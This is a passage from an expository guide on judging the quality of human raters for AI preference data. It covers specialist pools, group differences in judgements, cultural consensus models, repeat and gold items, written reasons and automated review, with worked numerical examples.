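A buyer can avoid the situation in the first example by sending specialist items only to specialists. Google reportedly did the opposite in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes guidance, first reported by TechCrunch, for contract raters at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance was to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of expertise, instead of skipping the prompt.

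Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. A rater with no medical training can judge whether a medical answer is well laid out, but their overall rating is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. If Google compared raters on such items, it would need to use the notes to avoid penalising a doctor for disagreeing with people who had judged only the layout.

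Nvidia used separate pools of raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They applied the same outlier filter within each pool. After filtering, kappa was almost identical for general raters (0.896), scientists (0.894) and programmers (0.897). Because the filter itself raises kappa, these figures do not show whether the specialists agreed with one another more than the general raters did.

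Separate pools help only with errors that most members of the pool can recognise. If 10% of a medical pool's comparisons contain an error that only a cardiologist would notice, the other doctors take the place of the generalists in the first example, and the result is the same.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the largest public analysis of disagreement among physicians, covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered that rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that removing unusual physicians would achieve little. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty.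 The rate was only 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain.

Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements. This shows that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, but it does not rule out schools of thought. The example panel contains two such schools, yet rater identity would explain none of the variation in its labels if the software shuffles the sides, because each rater would still pick the left-hand response about half the time. HealthBench's data cannot show whether the physicians belonged to such schools, because 94.1% of its cases had only two physicians and no physician judged the same case twice.

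### Differences between countries and social groups

People from different places also differ in what they find offensive, unsafe or helpful. For the D3CODE dataset, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries judged whether sentences were offensive. Their judgements differed substantially between regions, and these differences were partly related to raters' moral values. Jafari and colleagues reported that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement in DICES, the collection of chatbot safety ratings. PRISM extended this research to preferences between chatbots by collecting ratings of live conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

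A difference between group averages does not tell a buyer how well members of each group agree with one another. In 2024, Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced a set of measures called GRASP for this purpose. One measure is Krippendorff's alpha within a group. Another is a similar reliability figure for pairs of raters from different groups. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index:

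GAI = (reliability within the group)/(reliability between the group and everyone else)

An index above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. In the example panel, agreement is 0.64 within each group and 0.26 between them, so the index is about 2.5 for both.

Real groups can be much less distinct. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) applied GRASP to American raters' judgements in two datasets, one of YouTube comments on news videos labelled for offensiveness and one of social media comments labelled for toxicity.

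| Group | News: within | News: between | News: index | Social media: within | Social media: between | Social media: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 1.19 | 0.283 | 0.258 | 1.10 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.90 | 0.185 | 0.237 | 0.78 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 1.17 | 0.292 | 0.266 | 1.10 |
| Men | 0.178 | 0.149 | 1.20 | 0.235 | 0.259 | 0.91 |
| Women | 0.156 | 0.150 | 1.04 | 0.283 | 0.251 | 1.13 |

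Republicans agreed with outsiders slightly more than with each other in both datasets. Men appeared to be a distinct group in one dataset but not in the other. Combining party and gender did not give more stable results, as the index for Democratic men was 1.15 for the news comments and 0.64 for the social media comments. Ratings of individual comments could also be unexpected. One comment insulted Democrats, but only 66% of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans.

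Pandita and colleagues also removed raters whose CrowdTruth quality score was below 0.1. This removed 8 Democrats, 9 Republicans and 8 Independents for the news comments, and 3 Democrats, 12 Republicans and 2 Independents for the social media comments. Most of the raters removed for the social media comments were Republicans. This does not prove that CrowdTruth is biased against Republicans, because the counts also depend on how many raters from each party were in the pool, but it is a reason for buyers to check removal rates by group.

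### The limits of demographic prediction

These weak group patterns support the common objection that a rater's demographics do little to predict how that person will judge a particular item. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding a separate component for each demographic group helped a model predict individual raters' toxicity judgements. The extra components did not significantly improve its predictions. The researchers warned against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

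In later work published in 2025, Orlikowski and other colleagues found that language models could learn to predict raters' judgements better when given the raters' demographic details during training. But most of the gain came from learning the habits of individual raters, who were identifiable from their combination of details, and the models learned little about the demographic groups.

The objection is largely right about individuals, but a characteristic that barely predicts one person's score can still affect how many people in a group lose work. In the sentiment data described earlier, White raters agreed with the majority only slightly more than Black raters did. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen White rater would score higher than a randomly chosen Black rater about 55% of the time, and race would explain less than 1% of the variation in scores. But a cut-off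 would still remove a noticeably larger share of Black raters than of White raters.

Demographic categories may also be too broad. Two people from the same country can differ in religion, region, age and profession, and any of these might matter more than nationality for a given prompt. Narrower categories could capture more of this variation, but they leave fewer raters in each group, which makes the estimates less stable.

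### Quotas and scores within groups

Recruiting raters by quota makes it less likely that a group's views are missing, and it lets a buyer check whether labels differ by group. But one rater cannot represent a whole country, so a buyer needs several raters from each group to learn about that group's views.

Quotas do not fix the agreement score either. If the example panel had five members from each group, everyone's expected pairwise agreement would be 0.71. The score would no longer favour group A, whose original figure was 0.78, but a buyer who kept a 75% cut-off could reject careful raters from both groups.

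Another proposal is to compare raters only with members of their own group. This would work well in the example panel, where both groups would score 0.82, but it requires the buyer to know which grouping matters. If the buyer divided the panel by gender when the real division was religious, members of the minority religion would still lose points for disagreeing with the majority. Comparing the Republicans in Pandita and colleagues' study only with each other would have slightly lowered their average agreement.

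Scores that compare raters only with members of their own group would also rest on less data. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a large pool and three randomly chosen raters judge each comparison. Only 36% of the comparisons a member judges would also be judged by at least one other member. The buyer could assign more raters from the group to each comparison, but that would raise the cost.

People who share a view may not share a nationality, gender or party, so raters' previous answers are a better guide than demographics to whom they resemble. Buyers should therefore use demographic information to recruit raters and audit removals, not to decide what a particular rater should have answered.

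## Cultural consensus theory and groups with different shared answers

A buyer who wants to group raters by their previous answers can use cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. An anthropologist might ask villagers which diseases are contagious without knowing what the village believes or which villagers know those beliefs best. The method estimates both from the answers alone. Unlike a plain agreement score, it also includes a check on whether the people share one set of answers.

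### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, explain the idea with tennis. People who know the game give the same answers to questions about it because they draw on the same knowledge, while people who don't know it guess differently. Someone who often agrees with the others therefore probably knows more. The paper cites fieldwork by the anthropologist James Boster, who led people through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them to name each plant. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

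The step from agreement to knowledge depends on three assumptions:

- Common truth: one answer key applies to everyone.
- Local independence: once the key is fixed, each person answers independently of the others.
- Homogeneity of items: each person has the same competence, meaning the same probability of knowing the answer, on every question.

In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) worked out the mathematics for yes-or-no questions. Their model is equivalent to the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene if people guess without favouring either answer.

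Preference labels can break each assumption. Contested comparisons have no common truth, and raters who copy the same chatbot are not independent. Competence can also vary from item to item, since a doctor who catches errors in medical answers may have no special skill at judging poems. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that unequal difficulty does little harm. But their method works poorly when some people confidently hold a different answer, and they suggest that preferences need other kinds of models. A taste that most raters share can still fit the model, because the model has no information about why people agree.

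### From matches to competence

Suppose rater i knows the shared answer to a two-way comparison with probability D_i, and otherwise guesses with equal chances for each side. Raters i and j both know the answer with probability D_i × D_j, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The probability of a match is therefore

M_ij = D_i × D_j + (1 - D_i × D_j)/2

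which rearranges to

2M_ij - 1 = D_i × D_j

The left side is the pair's agreement corrected for guessing. A buyer can calculate it without knowing a single correct answer.

One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, but three raters give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose raters 1 and 2 match on 86% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 77%, and raters 2 and 3 on 74%. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two figures that involve rater 1 and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other raters' competences:

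D_1 = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

Rater 2's competence is then 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and rater 3's is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. Counting lucky guesses, the three raters pick the shared answer 95%, 90% and 80% of the time.

Ten raters give 45 equations, one per pair, for ten unknown competences. Because of chance errors, no set of competences satisfies all the equations, so the method finds the set whose products come closest to the corrected matches. It then infers the answer key from a vote in which each rater has weight log((1 + D)/(1 - D)). This is the log-odds weight of the one-coin model, written in terms of competence.

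Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from matches between students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The key inferred from all 41 students was right on 39 questions and missed only one about the star of the film *Spartacus*, whom most of them misidentified. A key inferred from just four students, two of them weak, was right on 37. McCoy and Prelec point out that consensus models aim to recover the consensus answer, which may be wrong, and they built their alternative for such cases.

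The estimates for individuals are less precise than that correlation suggests. Batchelder and Romney simulated ten raters answering 50 questions. For raters with a true competence of 0.6, the estimates averaged very close to 0.6 but had a standard deviation of about 0.12. Even with the true answer key, the standard deviation would still have been 0.11, so a buyer who wants more precise scores needs to ask more questions.

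The method also needs more raters per item than the one to five that buyers usually pay for. The screened InstructGPT raters, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, would have a competence of about 0.67 if they were equally good and shared one answer key. By Batchelder and Romney's calculations, nine raters with a competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of questions with 99% confidence.

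### Checking for a single answer key

A buyer can arrange the corrected agreement figures in a square table, with one row and one column for each rater. If all the raters share an answer key, each figure is the product of the two raters' competences, so one list of competences explains the whole table. If groups of raters have different keys, one list is not enough. Roughly, the table's first eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern the best single list explains, and the second measures how much another list would add.

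Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times the second and every rater's loading on the first factor to be positive. Researchers now often use 3 as the threshold for the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second.

The students' test data passed the check, with eigenvalues of 13.95 and 2.71. Data from interviews in urban Guatemala, where 24 people sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, also passed. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second explained 8%. But when 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. The researchers then checked whether the other 12 people formed a culture of their own, but that check failed too, and they concluded that the people they interviewed had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and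 cold remedies. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that raters belong to two groups with clear views.

In the example panel, every rater's true competence is 0.80, and corrected agreement is 0.64 within a group and 0.256 between groups. The results below vary the sizes of the two groups and also use 0.64 on the diagonal of the rater-by-rater table, where each rater is paired with themselves.

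| Members of group A and group B | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Estimated competence, group A | Estimated competence, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 5.38 | 1.02 | 5.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 7 and 3 | 4.94 | 1.46 | 3.37 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 6 and 4 | 4.61 | 1.79 | 2.57 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 and 5 | 4.48 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With only two of its ten raters in group B, the panel passes the check easily. Its ratio is slightly higher than the students' 5.15, although chance errors lowered the students' ratio and the panel's figures contain none. The buyer would conclude that everyone shares one answer key and that group B's members know it only 40% of the time. (The original method ignores the diagonal, which lowers that estimate to about 36%.) The panel fails the check only when at least four of its ten raters are in group B.

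Changing the mix of items would not make the eigenvalue ratio reveal the smaller group. With eight raters against two, the ratio is lowest, at 4, when half the comparisons are contested. The groups then match no more often than chance, and group B's estimated competence is zero. If every comparison is contested, the second eigenvalue falls to zero and the ratio looks perfect. Only the rule that competence estimates must be positive would then reveal the division, because group B's would be -0.80. More generally, if all raters are equally careful and chance errors are small, a single dissenting group that makes up less than a quarter of the panel cannot push the ratio below 3.

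Batchelder and Romney call the eigenvalue check a "mild" test. Comparing pairs of raters is a stricter test, which a buyer can also use with Dawid-Skene. If all raters shared group A's answer key, their errors against it would be uncorrelated, but the errors of the two members of group B have a correlation of 0.60.

### Models with several answer keys

In 2012, Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the theory to groups with different answer keys. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) did the same for answers on a continuous scale. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) covered ordered categories, such as "slightly better" and "much better".

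In these models each person belongs to one group, and competence measures how well the person knows that group's answers. For two-way comparisons, the corrected agreement between raters from different groups becomes

2M_ij - 1 = D_i × D_j × (1 - 2c)

where c is the share of comparisons on which the two keys differ. In the example panel this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.256. Low agreement between the groups no longer counts against anyone's competence, and all ten raters can score 0.80.

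The model has to find the groups, the keys and the competences together. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe a fast approximate procedure, which in outline works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one group and estimate its key.
2. Find the person who fits the key worst. If the fit is below a chosen threshold, start a new group with that person's own answers as its key.
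3. Move each person to the group whose key fits best, estimate the keys again, and repeat until everyone fits well enough.

They measure fit by correlation, but corrected agreement can replace it for the example panel. A member of group B has a corrected agreement of 0.32 with group A's key, so whether group B is separated depends on the threshold the buyer chooses. If the threshold is 0.5, that rater starts a new group, and the other member of group B joins it because the two have a corrected agreement of 0.64. If the threshold is 0.3, all ten raters stay together.

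Gürkan and Suchow's full model, iDLC-CCT, has no such cut-off. It infers the number of groups with a Dirichlet process, which allows any number of groups and adds one when the data support it. The model also takes a numerical description of each item from a pretrained neural network and learns how each group's answers depend on that description. This lets it predict answers to new questions, which the older versions can't do because they learn every answer separately. For example, ratings of one joke can help it predict ratings of a similar one.

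They tested the model on 40 datasets of ratings of subjects such as jokes, risks, healthy food, leaders and first impressions of faces. On average, a version with one answer key explained 33% of the variation in the ratings, and the version with several keys explained 41%. The typical prediction error fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

No dataset was fitted best by a single answer key, and the average was almost five groups. Some of these groups were negligible. For judgements of how old a face looked, the model found two groups, but the reported spread of membership implies that one contained fewer than 1% of the raters. The number of groups also depended on the model's other assumptions. In the ratings of leaders, the model found six or seven groups, but only one when it no longer allowed for some people using more of the rating scale than others, and ten when it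 assumed that everyone was equally competent.

A buyer should therefore not treat an inferred group as an established fact about the raters. Inferred groups may still be more useful than demographic categories, since the groups in the leadership data did not match the raters' demographic characteristics.

Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus Theory*, applied a simpler version to a survey of 2,105 American adults. They found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. Each person was asked 62 questions, whereas two raters on a preference project may have no items in common. Gürkan and Suchow note that the eigenvalue method assumes few missing answers, an assumption most preference datasets would violate.

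### Applying the theory to language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared language models with human respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They asked ten models to answer as people from each of ten countries would, using six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then estimated two answer keys in each of 12 subject areas, one for the people and one for the models.

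The models agreed with one another more closely than people did on corruption and religious values, where the two keys matched on at least 80% of the questions. They also did so on science and technology, but there the keys matched on only 36% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 48% in the others. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed less closely than people did.

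Pothugunta and Lalor also scored people and models against a joint answer key. In some subject areas, the models had higher average competence than the human respondents. The researchers warn that this means the models' answers were closer to the majority's, not that the models had better cultural knowledge.

The study's design probably exaggerates how closely the models agree, because six sets of answers from the same model are not independent. Its competence formula also ignores whether a respondent's value is positive or negative, so a respondent who consistently opposed the majority would score as highly competent.

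*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the eigenvalue check to panels of four personas, all played by the same language model. Each panel represented one of 20 countries and judged 310 scenarios. Every panel passed, with a median ratio of 23.3 for one model and 22.2 for another. The paper reasonably concludes that the personas in each panel share a coherent consensus, but that consensus may come from the underlying model rather than the country. The check cannot identify the source of agreement, a serious limitation if some raters may be colluding.

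### Scoring raters within an inferred group

A buyer could use a model with several answer keys to score each rater against the key for that rater's group. This requires a record of who gave each answer and enough comparisons shared between raters. Suppose 500 raters each judge 200 comparisons, with three randomly chosen raters per comparison. Any two raters will share about 0.8 comparisons on average, so nearly half of the pairwise agreement table will be empty and most of the remaining entries will depend on a single comparison.

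The buyer could fill the table by giving everyone a common set of items. In the example panel, members of the same group match on 82% of comparisons and members of different groups on 62.8%. With 50 common comparisons, two raters from different groups would still have a match rate closer to 82% than to 62.8% about 7% of the time. With 200, that would fall to less than 1%. Once the buyer knows both groups' keys, five contested comparisons would be enough to place a new rater in the right group more than 99% of the time.

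Competence remains difficult to estimate in small groups, because the match rate between two members gives only the product of their competences. A corrected agreement of 0.64 could come from two raters at 0.80, or from one at 1.00 and another at 0.64. Their matches with other groups can help to estimate each rater's competence separately. A rater with no group, such as a lone expert among generalists, would still look careless.

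Scoring raters within groups can also give bad raters high scores. Suppose three raters always pick the longer response. Because they always agree with one another, the model can give them their own answer key and a competence of 1.00, higher than any careful member of the example panel would get. Raters who copy the same chatbot or share their answers would score equally well. Gürkan and Suchow say it is an open question how well iDLC-CCT would resist people who coordinate their answers.

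Raters who click at random independently are not protected in this way, because their corrected agreement with everyone is about zero. But if the procedure lets any rater who fits poorly start a new group, even a random clicker gets an answer key made from their own clicks. A minimum group size would prevent this, but in the example panel, a minimum of three would exclude both members of group B and still admit the three raters who always pick the longer response.

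A better safeguard is to test each inferred group on comparisons where the other groups agree. Members of group B give the common answer on 90% of those comparisons. If the common answer is the longer response 70% of the time, raters who always pick the longer response will match the common answer only 70% of the time. Raters who copy a good chatbot might still pass, so the buyer would need other evidence to catch them. The test also assumes that minority raters share most of the majority's judgements, so even a group of careful raters would fail if they disagreed with the others on nearly everything.

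## Judging raters without comparing them with their peers

A buyer can test raters without comparing their answers with other people's. The tests below differ in cost and in the kinds of bad work they catch, and some still depend on the majority's judgement, though less obviously.

### Repeated, swapped and reworded items

The simplest test is to show a rater the same comparison twice. In the example panel, a careful rater from either group repeats their earlier choice 82% of the time, while a random clicker does so half the time. If the buyer repeats 20 comparisons and requires at least 14 matching answers, about 5% of careful raters in each group fail, as do 94% of random clickers. By comparison, Toloka's rule banned 46% of group B in a single check.

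Real raters are less consistent than the panel. A rater who repeats a choice 68% of the time, the average in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would fail that test 47% of the time. Participants in that study chose the same side again on 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better", but on only 58.6% of those first marked "slightly better". A buyer should therefore mostly repeat comparisons where the rater first expressed a strong preference.

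Repeated items are most useful where peers are least useful. Liu and colleagues compared them with checks against an expert's answers, and found that repeats have the lower theoretical limit on error when

1 - δ ≥ average of 4 × |p - 1/2| × |p_e - 1/2|

Here δ is the chance that a fully careful rater changes an answer, p is the probability that a member of the population prefers response A, and p_e is the probability that the expert does. The right side is 1 when everyone always prefers the same response and 0 when opinion is evenly divided. If both probabilities are 0.7, the right side is only 0.16, and almost any careful rater's consistency would exceed that.

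A rater who always clicks on the left gets a perfect consistency score when the same pairs are repeated unchanged. If the buyer swaps the sides the second time, that rater picks the opposite response in every pair and scores zero. Swapping does not catch a rater who always picks the longer response. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used reversed repeats when raters scored how similar two responses were. Every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, although alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. One point is a generous margin, since two different raters also came that close 81.5% of the time.

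Some inconsistency in a rater's scores is a sign of learning. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored a set of images after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The changes suggested that the rater had become better at noticing errors in how the images represented the community.

### Four kinds of response

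Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording or context can reverse it.
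- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a response the rater did not read.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes. It is usually stable, but it may still be forming.

They first looked in PRISM for people who had scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

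The researchers inferred these categories from the content because they could not observe what the raters were thinking. They examined only inconsistent answers, so the count of 25 non-attitudes does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

Ghafouri and colleagues' other test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompts were repeated exactly, so they compared each rater's scores on similar prompts. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

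That pair may not have been fully equivalent, because its average scores also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. On a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters had gaps that large. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of responses reversed the intended order by more than 15 points.

### How a consistency filter changes the result

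To study filtering, the researchers scored each rater for consistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters with a low ratio counted as consistent.

The researchers report that filtering on this score reversed the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The details in their appendix imply smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent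 half reversed 11. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, in which case the filter alone would reverse about 11% of verdicts, which is still a large change.

This filter doesn't check whether raters agree with one another, but it can still change a developer's standard for harm. The consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful than other raters did, so keeping only them would make the standard stricter, though not necessarily better. A theme can contain both harmless and dangerous prompts. A careful rater who tells them apart will give more varied scores than one who marks every prompt about self-harm as dangerous, so the measure may reward some raters for making fewer distinctions.

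Buyers cannot avoid inconsistent raters by screening for a certain type of person, because race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. In the statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variation and the rater for only about 11%. Someone can be consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another, so it may make more sense to discard a rater's answers on a particular theme than to remove the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

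A consistent rater can also misunderstand the task in the same way every time. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass a repeat test. To find such differences, the researchers recommend interviewing raters and comparing how groups respond to the same items.

For routine projects, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should act in social situations, repeated the same 20 scenarios for every participant and weighted participants by their consistency instead of removing anyone.

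### Gold items with a defensible answer

Gold items can be fair to minority raters if the reference answer does not depend on taste. One way to write such items is to damage a response on purpose. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes checks in which a simple change to a response justified a low score on a particular quality. The team removed raters who repeatedly failed and had other raters redo their work. The study of similarity between responses included pairs of identical responses, which an attentive rater should recognise.

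Such items catch raters who click at random. They also catch raters who always choose by position or length, if the buyer varies which side the correct response is on and whether it is the longer one. If every damaged response is also the shorter one, a rater who always picks the longer response will get a perfect score.

Gold items can also reveal that a rater has misread a criterion, but only if they test that criterion. If the instructions put accuracy ahead of warmth, the buyer could pair a plain, correct answer with a kind answer that contains a clear error. A rater who repeatedly chooses the kind answer has misunderstood the instructions or missed the error. Passing these items is only a minimum standard, because catching obvious errors does not show that a rater checks carefully for subtle ones.

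### Time, behaviour and the rater's state

Very fast work is easy to detect. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday events last, required at least five seconds per task. It then estimated each worker's competence with MACE and discarded the answers of the lowest-scoring worker, so removal still depended on agreement with peers. A minimum time alone misses anyone who waits before clicking, and a high minimum could penalise an expert who recognises an error at once.

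Subtler signs of behaviour are hard to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and that raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed more often. But going back and forth may reflect careful thought about a contested comparison. If buyers decide which behaviour is "good" by checking whether it goes with agreement, they are again comparing raters with their peers.

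A rater's behaviour can also change during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for changes caused more by sustained stress or distressing material than by ordinary fatigue. It hypothesizes that raters under strain start to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The audit would look for preferences that drift within a session, after a run of sensitive prompts, or across many raters when working conditions change.

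If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response, the overall preference for that response rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels will not remove the shift, because it is always in the same direction. Agreement scores will not reveal it either if the raters' colleagues work under the same conditions.

The proposal contains no data from raters, and its planned pilot would test only the responses of finished models. A buyer could test the idea more directly by having raters judge a few early items again at the end of a shift. A consistent move in their choices towards one style of response would be more informative than a general drop in consistency.

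### Written reasons

Asking raters for reasons makes it easier to separate a mistake from a defensible minority view. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI* on 500 items about whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or neither. Four raters chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who chose it still accepted their own reason.

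One item paired a text in which a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the statement that it could cost as much as $5. One rater had called this a contradiction because the text gave a price of 5 or 6 cents. On review, that rater rejected the reason, since a minimum price does not rule out a higher one. Two of the other three raters accepted the reason, so a vote would have kept the label even though the rater who gave it had withdrawn it.

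Raters stood by 88.6% of their own reasons. After this self-check, the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead required at least two of the other three raters to accept a reason, the average fell to 1.28. Some of the additional reasons rejected may have been errors missed by the raters who wrote them, but the rule also lets peers remove an unusual reading.

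The method has not been tested on preference labels. For the goldfish poems, "the rhymes are neat" and "the other poem is more surprising" would both be valid reasons, as a buyer should want. Random clickers would struggle to write reasons like these unless they used a chatbot. The method is also expensive, since each rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or nearly 20 minutes of paid work per item across the four raters. A buyer could reserve it for raters whose work already looks doubtful.

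### Predicting a rater from their own labels

A cheaper method looks for a pattern in labels the rater has already given. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, showed a language model ten of a rater's labels and asked it to predict the others. They treated raters as inconsistent if their labels were hard to predict. A rater with a minority view can count as consistent if the model can infer that view from the examples.

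They tested the method on the same two datasets of offensive and toxic comments that Pandita and colleagues used to study political groups. Requiring an F1 score of at least 0.45 kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in the other. The language model then predicted each political group's combined labels better than it did after CrowdTruth filtering. For Democrats, F1 was 0.696 with this method and 0.669 with CrowdTruth in the first dataset, and 0.616 and 0.449 in the second. These results do not establish that the remaining raters were better, because the same language model selected predictable raters and then predicted their labels.

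The filter removes 30% to 45% of raters, which is a large loss, and it may still miss many random clickers. If a rater and the model each choose "offensive" half the time, independently of each other, the expected F1 score is about 0.5, which is above the cut-off. In the larger dataset, raters judged comments in sets of 20, which left only about ten labels to test. Someone who always picks the longer response would be easy to predict and would pass. A minority rater would fail if the model did not capture the view behind their labels, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could cause this.

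### Asking how another group would judge

Raters can also show that they are paying attention by predicting other people's judgements. Pandita and colleagues asked raters whether they found a comment offensive and whether people with other political views would. They call the second answer vicarious.

Independents predicted Democrats' judgements (reliability 0.183) about as well as Democrats matched one another (0.176). Democrats did worst, when predicting Republicans' judgements (0.127). All these figures are low, so even the best predictions are a poor substitute for recruiting members of the group.

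Pandita and colleagues used the method to study groups, but a buyer could adapt it to check individuals. For each item, a member of group B who understands group A's taste could give one answer for group B's preference and another for group A's. If both sets of answers were 90% accurate, the rater would have shown care without having to hide a minority view. Someone clicking at random would be right only half the time on each set. The method needs two answers per item and a sensible choice of groups. It also tests knowledge of other people, so a careful rater who has never met anyone from the other group could fail.

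### When a language model reviews the raters

A language model can apply several of these checks cheaply, and companies such as Scale AI already use automated reviewers. The fairness of the review depends on what the model has to decide.

A language model can judge whether a written reason supports a label, without choosing the correct label itself. GPT-4 did this fairly well on the VariErr data. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most doubtful, 46 were errors by the raters' own later judgement, compared with 47 for the best ranking based on peers' judgements, though GPT-4 was less accurate over the full list. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had models write the reasons as well. The models produced reasons for almost every possible label, so a second step had to score the reasons and remove weak ones. Removing them brought the results closer to the answers of 100 people, up to a point,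 but Zuo and colleagues warn that too strict a threshold can also discard correct information.

The risk is greater when reviewers score raters against a model's choice of the better response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave its judge models the human raters' guidelines and up to eight example comparisons. If most examples reflect one group's taste, the model may apply that taste to everyone. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that when the goal is accuracy against individual raters' labels, the best possible judge always predicts the majority vote. In the example panel, such a judge would choose the response group A prefers on contested comparisons, so members of group B would match it 66% of the time, the same rate at which they matched the consensus.

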